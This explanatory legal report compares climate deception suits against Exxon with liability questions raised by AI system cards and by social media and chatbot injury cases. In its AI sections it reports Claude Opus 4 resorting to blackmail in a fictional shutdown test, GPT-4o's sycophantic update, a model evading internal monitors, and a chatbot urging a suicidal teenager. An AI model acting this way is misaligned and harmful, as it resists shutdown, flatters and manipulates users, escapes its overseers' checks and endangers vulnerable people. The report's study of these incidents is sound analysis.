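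Exxon's leaders publicly dismissed this kind of work. Chief executive Lee Raymond said in 1999 that climate projections relied on "completely unproven climate models, or more often, sheer speculation", and his successor called the models "not competent" in 2013, as Fortune (2023) reported.

Exxon replied that its understanding had developed along with that of other scientists. A spokesman told Scientific American that the company's research had led to nearly 150 papers, including more than 50 peer-reviewed publications that anyone could read. In 2015 Exxon accused journalists and activists of cherry-picking employees' statements, and in 2023 it said that some people had recast "well intended, internal policy debates" as disinformation, according to Michigan Public (2023).

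Exxon's publications are good evidence against the claim that it hid the basic science. Five of the 12 documents in the accuracy study were public, and the study's finding that Exxon's forecasts matched everyone else's implies that the company had no great secret. The publications are weaker evidence against a claim of deception, because a company that publishes careful work in journals and then tells the public that such work is speculation may still be misleading the much larger audience that does not read journals. The tobacco companies lost their racketeering case partly because of a similar gap between their research and their public statements.

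The projections are only limited evidence of intent. A forecast that turned out to be right in 2019 may have looked very uncertain to the executive who read it in 1982. Besides the scientists' calculations, a court would need evidence of what Raymond and others believed when they spoke. Two of the three researchers disclosed that they had given expert help in some of the lawsuits. Their involvement is a reason to check their method, which other scientists can do by repeating the comparison with the same documents and temperature records.

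### Why the climate suits are about deception

Early climate lawsuits challenged emissions directly. Several states and New York City sued to cap power companies' carbon dioxide emissions. In *American Electric Power Co. v. Connecticut* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act had displaced such claims under federal common law, because Congress had given the Environmental Protection Agency the job of regulating those emissions. The Court left open whether people could sue under state law.

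Later plaintiffs therefore built their cases on state law and on what the oil companies told their customers. *City and County of Honolulu v. Sunoco LP* (2023) became the model. Honolulu and its water utility sued Sunoco, Exxon and other companies in 2020 for nuisance, trespass, negligent failure to warn and strict-liability failure to warn. They allege that the companies knew what burning their products would do, gave no warning and campaigned to make the public doubt the science. As a result, they say, people burned more fuel, the seas rose further, and the city has to pay to protect its roads and water pipes.

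The companies answered that the case was still about emissions, because greenhouse gases from all over the world had caused the damage. The Hawaii Supreme Court disagreed and let the case proceed. Under Honolulu's theory, the companies could sell as much oil as they liked without liability if they warned their customers and did not mislead them. Hawaii would be enforcing an ordinary duty to warn and not to deceive, as it could against a ladder manufacturer. In *Cipollone*, Justice Stevens had similarly distinguished a duty not to lie from a requirement about smoking. But the Hawaii judges were deciding whether to dismiss the case, so they took the city's allegations as true. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to review the ruling in January 2025.

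This framing helps the plaintiffs avoid federal law, but it makes causation harder to prove. Honolulu has to show that warnings and honest advertising would have reduced the amount of oil people burned, and that the reduction would have been large enough to matter in Hawaii. Proving that burning oil warms the planet is not enough. Drivers who have known about climate change for thirty years still buy gasoline, often because they have no other way to get to work. The city can reply that the alleged campaign also delayed laws and cleaner technology that would have given those drivers a choice. That is plausible, but nobody has yet had to quantify the effect for a jury.

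Other courts have accepted the companies' view that such suits are really about emissions. The federal appeals court in New York ruled against New York City in 2021, reasoning that pollution crossing state and national borders needs a single federal rule. In 2024 and 2025, trial judges in Baltimore and New Jersey dismissed suits that alleged deception.

### Suncor v. Boulder in the Supreme Court

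The U.S. Supreme Court is now considering that disagreement. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued Exxon and the Canadian company Suncor in 2018 over the costs of adapting to climate change. They allege that the companies hid the dangers of their products, but their claims also rest on the production and marketing of fossil fuels, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Cert Grant in Climate Case* (2026), so they are less purely about deception than Honolulu's.

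In May 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court held that federal law did not preempt Boulder's claims. The companies appealed, arguing that federal environmental statutes block the suit and that Colorado would be interfering in foreign affairs if it made companies pay for the effects of worldwide emissions.

In *Suncor Energy, Inc. v. Commissioners of Boulder County* (2026), the companies asked the U.S. Supreme Court whether federal law bars state-law claims for injuries caused by the effects of interstate and international greenhouse gas emissions on the climate. When the justices took the case in February, they added the question of whether they had the power to hear it. They can ordinarily review only a state court's final judgment, and Boulder's case has not gone to trial.

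The justices heard argument on October 5, 2026. Only eight are taking part, because Justice Samuel Alito is not participating, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Suncor Energy (U.S.A.) Inc. v. County Commissioners of Boulder County*. If they split evenly, or decide that they lack jurisdiction, the Colorado ruling will stand and Boulder can continue its lawsuit. The court should rule before next summer, according to CU Boulder Today's *A landmark Boulder climate case is heading to SCOTUS. What's at stake?* (2026).

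Kusnetz (2026) reported in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* that the decision could determine whether more than two dozen similar claims go ahead. A broad ruling for the companies would probably end most of them, including Honolulu's, because the damage in all of them comes from emissions. The justices could instead rule more narrowly, barring claims about producing and selling fuel but not claims about lying to customers. If Boulder wins at the Supreme Court, it will still have to prove its case. Republicans in Congress have introduced bills to protect fossil fuel companies from such suits, much as Congress once protected cigarette companies from many warning claims.

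An AI developer could not easily use the companies' argument. Its chatbot's conversation with a user in Colorado is separate from its conversations with other users, and AI has no federal statute comparable to the Clean Air Act.

### New York's trial and a death in Seattle

No American jury has yet decided whether an oil company deceived the public about climate change. Exxon's projections and its executives' remarks are documented, but the plaintiffs have not proved that the executives meant to deceive people or that the deception increased emissions enough to cause the alleged damage.

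One related case did go to trial, and Exxon won. New York's attorney general sued the company in 2018 for misleading investors rather than the public. Exxon had told shareholders that it prepared for future climate regulation by assigning a cost to each ton of carbon dioxide, which would reach as much as $80 in some countries by 2040. The state alleged that the company used lower figures in its internal planning, which made its investments look safer than they were. Exxon explained that it used two measures, one to estimate how climate policies around the world would affect demand for oil and gas, and the other to estimate what a particular project's own emissions would cost.

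Justice Barry Ostrager heard the case without a jury and ruled for Exxon in December 2019. New York's securities law, the Martin Act, did not require the state to prove that Exxon intended to deceive anyone or that any investor relied on its statements. The state still had to prove that the statements would have misled a reasonable investor about something important, and the judge found that it had not. No investor testified to having been misled. At the end of the trial, the state had dropped its two other fraud claims, which required more proof.

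Ostrager wrote that this was a securities fraud case, not a climate change case, and that nothing in the ruling excused Exxon from responsibility for its emissions. The judgment therefore does not settle whether Exxon misled the public about climate science, but it shows how much a claim of deception can depend on matching a particular statement to a particular internal fact. The attorney general had two sets of figures that differed, but the judge accepted that they measured different things. A plaintiff who compares an AI developer's internal test results with its model card could lose for the same reason if the internal and published tests measured different things.

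In May 2025, Misti Leon sued Exxon and other oil companies in a Washington state court over the death of her mother, Juliana Leon. Juliana died of overheating in Seattle on June 28, 2021, when the temperature reached a record 108°F. The suit, *Leon v. Exxon Mobil Corp.*, alleges that the companies knew their products would make such heat more likely and failed to warn the public. It was widely described as the first to seek damages from oil companies for a single person's death in a climate disaster.

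Part of Leon's causal argument is fairly strong. Her mother died from the heat, and climate scientists concluded soon afterward that the heat wave would have been virtually impossible without human-caused warming. But Leon has the same difficulty as Honolulu, because she has to connect the death to the companies' silence and not just to their oil. The case has not gone to trial, and a ruling against Boulder would threaten it too.

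## AI safety tests as evidence of what a developer knew, 2019–2026

AI developers publish some of their own unfavorable findings in model cards and system cards, often on the day they release a model. Plaintiffs waited decades for the internal documents of tobacco, paint and oil companies.

Margaret Mitchell and eight co-authors proposed the model card in a 2019 paper, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They wanted each trained model to come with a short document listing its intended uses, the data its makers had tested it on, and its error rates for different groups of people, since a low average error rate can hide a high rate for one group. Their examples were two models for narrow tasks, one that detected smiles in photographs and one that scored online comments for toxicity.

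General-purpose chatbots have many uses, so the system cards that document them have grown longer. Willison's *System Card* (2025) reports that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was 120 pages long, nearly three times the length of the card for its previous model. The review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic's June 2026 card for two later models was 319 pages long.

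Developers also revise their system cards, which leaves a dated record of what they learned. The change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 shows that in September 2025 the company corrected its figures for a test involving impossible coding tasks, four weeks after publishing the right figures in a different document. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on September 3, and 19 days later the company replaced some scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the test wrongly. Honest mistakes like these are not fraud, but a company that discovers its published self-harm figures are too favorable and leaves them up actually knows from then on that it is misinforming readers.

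### What different findings would prove

Few courts have weighed findings like these, but the older cases suggest how they might. The clearest evidence of actual knowledge is a harm rate the developer measured itself. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic tested it on tens of thousands of prompts that plainly violated its usage policy, on subjects from biological weapons to suicide. The model's responses were harmless 98.43 percent of the time, so roughly one in 64 was harmful. Anthropic could not later deny knowing that the model sometimes helped with such requests. The figure would do little to help someone hurt after a long conversation, though, because each test was a single prompt and the rate is an average over many subjects. Anthropic labeled it as a single-message result and tested longer conversations separately, so the figure is not a half-truth like the 99 percent claim in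 the earlier chatbot example.

Some measured rates come from very artificial tests. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to fictional emails implying that it would soon be taken offline and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model resorted to blackmail in 84 percent of runs. Its instructions had told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail*. The result is almost no evidence of how often a customer will encounter blackmail. But after a real incident of this kind, it would make it hard for Anthropic to argue that nobody could have foreseen the incident. Developers may argue more narrowly that the particular chain of events was too novel to foresee. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, a scholarly article that does not bind any court, proposes that courts relax the foreseeability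 requirement for people physically injured by AI agents, on the ground that developers chose to build systems that are hard to predict.

Developers sometimes report that they cannot rule a danger out. Anthropic applied its "ASL-3" protections, a stricter set of safeguards and security controls, to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. It wrote that it had not determined whether the model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons enough to require them. The company knew only that the danger was a serious possibility, which would probably fall short of the actual knowledge that the California lead paint ruling requires. It could be enough for negligence, because the possible loss is so large that even a small probability justifies expensive precautions. Anthropic could point to the precautions it took. If a developer recorded the same doubt and released its model without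 extra safeguards, that record would be some of the plaintiff's best evidence.

A tester's worry is weaker evidence that a developer knew of a risk, but it can be good evidence that the developer was careless. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automated tests had gone well and that a small group of users who tried the update liked it, but that some expert testers had said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy that could settle the matter, and it sided with the users and launched the update. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

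A plaintiff would do better to argue that OpenAI ignored a warning sign than that it knew the update was dangerous. The testers' unease does not prove such knowledge, since they were mostly concerned about tone and had not identified sycophancy as the problem. User approval was poor evidence that the update was not sycophantic, because people tend to like being agreed with. OpenAI had also been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for model behavior discouraged it.

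OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024) reported that some early testers had used language suggesting a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." It described these instances as apparently benign but called for further study over longer periods. It also noted that a model that remembers details about a user could create dependence. By spring 2025, OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but had not made it part of its pre-launch checks. It added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests in October 2025, about 14 months after the card was published.

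The 2024 card is evidence that OpenAI knew of the risk, but not that anyone had been hurt. It became more useful to plaintiffs with each month that the company released updates without a test. OpenAI could reply that there was no established way to measure emotional reliance and that research takes time. Both points are fair, and a jury would have to decide whether 14 months was a reasonable time for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

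A developer may also dispute a result, sometimes with good reason, because judging a chatbot's reply is partly a matter of opinion. When OpenAI asked clinicians to rate replies in sensitive conversations, the clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Sincere disagreement is a defense to fraud but a weaker defense to negligence, because the developer must also have been reasonable in rejecting the result. Under the Declomycin ruling, for example, a company could not ignore a large number of complaints just because it doubted their cause.

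Outsiders and developers can also read the same results differently. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) reported that results on suicide and self-harm had worsened. *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian laboratory Simula, argues that the company reported such declines quietly beneath a reassuring headline, and finds comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. The criticism concerns emphasis, because Anthropic did disclose the results. It would matter most under consumer protection statutes like the one in Massachusetts, where the overall impression counts.

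Developers also revise the judgments in their cards. That September, in the card for the next version of these models, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low". It had become less certain after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. After such a revision, a company can no longer justify a new release by citing its earlier, lower estimate.

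Even good test results may carry less weight in future. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It also reported that the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to. A developer that has made such statements will find it harder to argue to a jury that an accident was unforeseeable because its tests were clean.

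### When skipping a test counts as knowledge

A company that skips a standard test may have constructive knowledge of what the test would have shown, but it is hard to decide when a test has become standard.

*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) described red-teaming as a widespread practice and noted that OpenAI's own testers had found that early versions of GPT-4 would help with self-harm and money laundering. It also noted that many of the behaviors red-teamers look for would not lead to liability, so a failed test is not necessarily evidence of a legal wrong. But a developer that released a chatbot in 2024 without checking how it handled self-harm could hardly claim that the risk was obscure.

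Sycophancy is a closer case. Researchers at Anthropic had published tests for it in 2022, more than two years before OpenAI's update. OpenAI could argue that few developers were using such tests to decide whether to launch, but that argument would not be conclusive. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 decision by Learned Hand's court about tugboats that missed a storm warning because they had no working radio receivers. Most tugs did without receivers, but the court found the owner at fault because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo. The paper argues that voluntary standards, such as the risk management framework of the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology, can also influence what courts consider reasonable.

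A developer's publications help set the standard for other developers. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training may degrade over a long conversation. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that violated its safeguards. Two months later, OpenAI reported results from a new set of long, difficult test conversations and published its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which introduced tests on emotional reliance and mental health. A competitor that now tests only single messages would struggle to argue that it could not have known that safeguards may weaken over long conversations.

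The plaintiff would still have to show that the missing test would have revealed the fault that caused the injury. Experts may have to run the test years later on an old version of the model, if the developer has kept one. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose a partial substitute, in which a court would treat an AI system's safety design as evidence of how careful its developer was.

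### The negligence formula with real and invented numbers

On October 27, 2025, in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that 0.15 percent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025). That gives:

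800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 users a week

OpenAI also tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The updated GPT-5 complied with the company's standards 91 percent of the time, up from 77 percent for the previous version. OpenAI deliberately chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, and it warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Multiplying the remaining 9 percent by 1.2 million therefore would not show how many people receive a bad reply each week. A reply could also fall short of the standards without being dangerous.

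The rest of the calculation needs numbers that OpenAI has not published. **All of the following are invented:**

- Before the update, 1 percent of the 1.2 million users received a seriously harmful reply each week, which is 12,000 people.
- One in 10,000 of those replies led to a death or grave injury that would not otherwise have happened. That is 1.2 a week, or about 62 a year.
- Each of these injuries represents a loss of $10 million, for a total of $624 million a year.

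Suppose the company is considering two precautions. One is a notice, shown whenever a conversation turns to suicide, that replies may become unsafe and that a crisis line is available. The other is a design fix, retraining the model and sending risky conversations to a safer one. OpenAI estimated that its actual changes reduced replies falling short of its standards by 65 percent. The example assumes injuries would fall by the same proportion. The formula compares the cost of each precaution, B, with the part of the expected loss, P × L, that the precaution would remove.

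| Precaution | Yearly cost (invented) | Injuries prevented a year | Loss avoided a year | Required by the formula? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice alone | $20 million | 3.1 (5 percent, invented) | $31 million | Yes |
| Design fix alone | $200 million | 40.6 (65 percent) | $406 million | Yes |
| Notice added after the design fix | $20 million | 1.1 (5 percent of the rest) | $11 million | No |

On these numbers, a company that did nothing would be negligent, and one that only displayed the notice probably would be too, because the design fix was worth far more than it cost. A court might well require a warning even after the fix is in place, although the last row seems to make one unnecessary. The judges in the polio vaccine case rejected a purely statistical approach to warnings, and the *Borel* court held that people have a right to decide whether to expose themselves to a danger, an interest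 the formula leaves out.

The answer also depends heavily on one of the invented numbers, the share of harmful replies that lead to an injury. If that share were one in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, the design fix would avoid only $41 million in losses and the notice only $3 million, and the formula would require neither. OpenAI has published an estimate of how many people are at risk but not of how often a harmful reply injures someone, and it may not know. The best evidence of that rate is probably in the company's conversation logs, which a plaintiff cannot see without a court's help.

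### Whom a published card can warn

A system card is a poor warning for consumers. The GPT-4o card discusses emotional reliance on page 20, under the heading "Societal Impacts". The passage says that OpenAI planned to do more research, but it offers users no advice. Even the asbestos labels that the Fifth Circuit criticized were on the package. OpenAI gave users less information still about the April 2025 update. It did not announce the change in advance, and it later admitted that its release notes had lacked detail. It promised to explain known limitations with future updates, which would be closer to a real warning if the explanation appeared in the app.

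Specialists do read the cards, and their objections sometimes lead to quick changes. Anthropic disclosed in its Fable 5 card that, in a narrow set of cases, it would alter users' requests without telling them, to avoid helping to develop competing frontier models. After a strongly negative reaction, the company changed this within 48 hours, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Users now see when a safeguard has moved them to a weaker model. If nobody had complained, an ordinary customer whose request Anthropic had altered would probably never have known, even though the practice was technically disclosed in the card.

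A card is most likely to warn deployers adequately. A business that plans to offer a model to patients or schoolchildren has a reason to read the technical documents and the staff to understand them. A developer in California would still have to meet the test in *Webb*, the asbestos pipe case, to rely on such a business to warn its own users. A general statement that the model may produce harmful content would be as vague as telling Johns-Manville that asbestos is dangerous.

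The Fable 5 card shows that a specific warning might need to tell deployers which safeguards the test results depend on. Anthropic dealt with the decline on suicide and self-harm largely through the system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model on claude.ai. A deployer that connects to the model directly writes its own instructions, so it needs to know that the reassuring results depend partly on text its product doesn't have. Ideally, it should also get a copy of that text. Similarly, OpenAI ran the tests for users under 18 in the GPT-6 Astra card with its protections for minors switched on, so a company building a homework app could not assume the same scores without them. If a developer knows that a deployer serves children and has left the safeguards out, a card on a website is unlikely to be enough warning.

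A model card does almost nothing to protect bystanders. A person attacked by a chatbot user has no reason to have read about the model and no way to act on the information. The developer can protect bystanders only by changing the product, restricting who can use it, or alerting someone who can intervene. The last option raises the separate question of whether the developer must warn others about a dangerous user.

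### Updates and released weights

The post-sale duty to warn is stronger for a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers, because the company can put a warning on every user's screen and repair the product without recalling it. On a Sunday in April 2025, OpenAI realized that the sycophantic update was not working as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

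If a company can roll back a model in a day, it is much harder to argue that recalls cost too much, although a rollback may still inconvenience users who depend on the newer version. A plaintiff could also argue that the post-sale rules do not apply, because the company provides its service anew in each conversation. The company would then have to act with reasonable care on what it currently knows, as it would at a first sale. This argument is attractive, especially where a company has changed a model several times under the same name, but courts may prefer to treat a chatbot like other products.

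A developer loses most of its control over a model once it releases the weights. Anyone with a copy can run it privately, alter it or remove its safety training, and the developer may not know who has. It can post a notice on the download page, write to the large hosting companies that offer the model, and publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone switch. Its position is closer to that of the insulation manufacturer whose product is already inside thousands of walls. The post-sale duty therefore narrows to the people the developer can realistically reach. The duty to test before release becomes more demanding, because a fault that would last a day on the developer's own servers could remain in circulation for years.

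### How test results reach a court

Published cards contain only a small part of what a developer knows. To get the rest, a plaintiff normally has to survive a motion to dismiss and then use discovery, the pretrial stage in which each side can demand relevant evidence from the other. In federal court, these demands must be proportionate to the needs of the case. A plaintiff might ask for the raw evaluation results, the red-teamers' reports, staff messages about whether to launch, and complaints from other users. A company has to preserve this material once it can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit. Lawyers can also question the testers under oath. The judge may keep trade secrets and other people's conversations confidential, so the public may never see evidence that decides a case.

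Plaintiffs can use the public documents to frame their discovery demands. In its August 2025 post on long conversations, OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards could become less reliable. A plaintiff injured earlier that year would ask for the first report of the problem and the names of the people who received it.

The developer may claim attorney-client privilege over some of its red-teaming. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that a company's privilege can cover what employees tell its lawyers so that the lawyers can give legal advice. As in the tobacco cases, the facts themselves are not privileged, so an engineer who saw the chatbot encourage self-harm must admit it if asked. The work-product doctrine separately protects material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation, though the other side can sometimes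 obtain factual material of this kind by showing a substantial need for it.

Companies have tried to use these protections to withhold reports on data breaches. Capital One's law firm hired the security company Mandiant to investigate a 2019 breach, and customers who sued asked for the report. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant for such work and would have needed a similar report even without a lawsuit. It had also shared the report with dozens of employees and several regulators.

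Most red-teaming would fail the same legal test, because developers do it before every major launch and use the results to decide what to fix. The privilege claim is much stronger when a lawyer orders a special safety test after a death to prepare a defense. But a company that relies on a favorable privileged safety test at trial will generally have to disclose the related results too.

Hearsay rules also favor the plaintiff. A party can usually introduce its opponent's statements as evidence that they are true, so a jury can consider a developer's admission in a system card. A developer that wants to use its own card to prove that its testing was thorough may need to call the testers as witnesses.

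Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars a plaintiff from using a safety measure taken after an injury to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. Without the rule, a company might hesitate to fix a dangerous product for fear that the fix would be used against it in court. If a user was injured in June 2025, for example, the plaintiff could not use OpenAI's October improvements to prove that the earlier model was defective. But if OpenAI argued that a safer model had not been feasible, the plaintiff could use the rise from 77 to 91 percent to rebut that argument.

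The rule covers only measures taken after the injury in the case. A user injured in December 2025 could introduce the October changes, and both users could introduce the 2024 card. Many courts also apply the rule to repairs but not to investigations of what went wrong. OpenAI's account of the sycophantic update contains both, so a judge might admit the passage on why the company launched the update and exclude the list of planned improvements. State courts follow their own versions of the rule. In *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that the state's version does not apply to strict liability claims, so a plaintiff there may be able to show the jury a later fix that a federal court would exclude.

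## Social media and chatbot injury cases, 2022–2026

In 2026, juries in two states saw internal messages in which Meta employees discussed how Facebook and Instagram affected children. The social media trials are the closest precedent for families suing chatbot companies. The families rely on many of the same legal theories and hope to obtain similar evidence.

Since 2022, thousands of young people, parents, school districts and governments have sued Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube's owner, Google, alleging that the companies designed their services to be addictive. California's courts grouped their cases under Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles, and the federal courts grouped theirs under Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland. A 1996 federal law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, generally protects online services from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiffs based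 their claims on features the companies had built, such as endless feeds, autoplay and beauty filters.

### The K.G.M. verdict

The first plaintiff to reach a jury was a 20-year-old woman identified in court papers as K.G.M. She testified that she began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and that becoming addicted worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled with her before trial. On March 25, 2026, the Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable (Huamani and Ortutay, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*, 2026). It awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70 percent.

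Jurors first decided that Meta had been negligent in designing or operating Instagram. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) then divided the warning claim into five questions, all of which the jury answered yes:

1. Did Meta know, or should it have known, that Instagram was dangerous or likely to be dangerous when a minor used it in a foreseeable way?
2. Did it know, or should it have known, that users would not realize this?
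3. Did it fail to warn adequately?
4. Would a reasonable platform designer or operator have given a warning or instructions on safe use?
5. Was the failure to warn a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.?

These questions required only that Meta knew or should have known of the danger, so the answers don't show whether jurors thought it actually knew. The punitive damages suggest they thought so, because to award them the jury also had to find malice, oppression or fraud.

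The jurors saw a 2018 document stating that to "win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens", according to Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026). Another, from 2020, showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely as older users to keep coming back to Facebook. These documents are good evidence that Meta wanted young users, but they don't prove it knew it was hurting them. The evidence on beauty filters comes closer to proving that, because experts Meta had hired agreed that the filters contributed to body-image problems among girls, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, kept them anyway. He testified that removing them would have been paternalistic and that the company had compromised by not recommending them.

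Meta blamed K.G.M.'s turbulent home life and pointed out that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. But her lawyers had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in causing them. Ten of the 12 jurors agreed that it was, one more than the law required.

In June 2026 Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict. The Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from K.G.M.'s lawyers, quotes her finding that Meta "never provided adequate warnings" about the harms its design features posed to minors. Meta and Google have said they will appeal.

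The verdict binds only the parties to that case, and other plaintiffs may do worse. The second test plaintiff, a Florida minor, settled with Google, TikTok and Snap but dropped the claims against Meta without payment days before jury selection, according to the Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny*. In September the two sides were arguing over whether jurors in the next trials should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes. A chatbot company will probably want to introduce similar evidence that a user's distress had other causes.

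### New Mexico and the states' settlement

New Mexico sued Meta under its consumer protection statute, so it didn't have to prove that a missing warning had injured a particular child. On March 24, 2026, a jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026). A briefing by the New Mexico Department of Justice explains how the jury reached the total:

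75,000 violations × $5,000 = $375 million

Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the state's public nuisance claim without a jury. In August he ruled that Meta's platforms were "a significant contributing cause" of a teen mental health crisis in New Mexico (Tech Policy Press, *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*). He ordered Meta to establish a $567 million fund, including $420 million for treatment (Michigan Public, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*, 2026). Rhode Island's highest court had rejected the argument that many separate poisonings in private homes were a public nuisance. Biedscheid accepted a comparable argument about teenagers' phone use, but his is a trial court's decision under another state's law.

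Twenty-nine other states sued Meta together in federal court, alleging that it had deployed features it knew were harmful and had misled the public about them. Meta asked Gonzalez Rogers to end the case before trial. It argued, among other things, that the standard psychiatric manuals don't list social media addiction as a disorder, and that if the disorder doesn't exist, denying that its products are addictive cannot be false.

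Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument in the *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Meta's executives had denied in general terms that the platforms were addictive, without mentioning a diagnosis. In 2021, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told Congress he did not believe the research suggested that its products were addictive. A reasonable person could take the executives' denials to mean that Meta did not design its platforms to make teenagers use them compulsively. The states had contrary evidence, including a 2019 company presentation that called addiction "common" on Instagram. In a 2023 survey, 56 percent of teenage Instagram users told the company they found it difficult to manage their time on social media. When a lawyer asked Zuckerberg under oath whether Meta knew that "problematic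 use" was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users, he answered yes.

The ruling established only that there was enough evidence for a trial. Meta could still have argued that "problematic use" differs from addiction, much as Exxon persuaded a New York judge that its two sets of carbon costs measured different things. Gonzalez Rogers declined to separate the terms at that stage because researchers and Meta's own employees had used them interchangeably. An AI developer could face the same dispute if it denies that its chatbot causes "dependence" while its researchers measure "emotional reliance".

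The trial opened in Oakland on August 18, 2026, before eight jurors whose verdict would have been only advisory, according to The Next Web's *'The young ones are the best ones'*. Eight days later, Meta and 51 attorneys general announced a settlement. Meta would pay at least $12.2 billion, and up to $17.1 billion if competitors accept similar terms, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026). The payments would run for ten years. Users under 18 would have a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent could lift, and an independent auditor would check compliance. A court order would also bar Meta from making further misleading statements about its safety features, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

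The states' settlement with Meta still needed court approval when they announced it. The states had accused Meta of documenting mental health harms internally and failing to warn parents, but the settlement sets no precedent on what the company had to disclose. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) points out that the settlement also does not directly affect the lawsuits by individuals and school districts.

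School districts are suing the companies to recover what they have spent on students' problems. In November 2026 a California appeals court declined to revive claims from four districts, in California, Florida, Washington and Rhode Island, agreeing with the trial court that they could not sue for negligence or nuisance, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. In the federal cases, however, Gonzalez Rogers had mostly rejected the argument that the districts' losses were too remote from the companies' conduct, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *MDL 3047 First Order re School District Complaint*. The first federal district to get a trial date settled in May 2026, and the next trial, for a district in Tucson, Arizona, is due in January 2027, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group. A school district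 that sued a chatbot company could therefore get a different answer in state court than in federal court.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Orlando, Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets users talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, and he became attached to one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. According to his mother's complaint, their conversations became romantic and sexual. He withdrew from his family, quit his school basketball team and saw a therapist, who did not know about the app. On February 28, 2024, he told the chatbot that he could come home to it right away. It urged him to, and he killed himself moments later.

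His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024. The defendants included Character Technologies, which makes the app; its two founders; and Google, which had employed the founders and later licensed the company's technology. Garcia brought claims for defective design and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence. The app displayed a notice that everything the characters said was made up. The notice might stop a user from believing a false statement, but it didn't warn that a child could become dependent on a character he knows is fictional. Garcia also alleged that some of the chatbots insisted they were real people, which would have undermined the notice.

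On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. The companies had asked her to dismiss it, so she had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true.

Conway treated Character.AI as a product insofar as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included failing to check users' ages and giving them no way to exclude indecent content. This distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot. A missing age check is clearly part of the app and a character's opinion about death is clearly an idea, but a tendency to agree with a distressed user comes from the model's training and appears only in what the chatbot writes.

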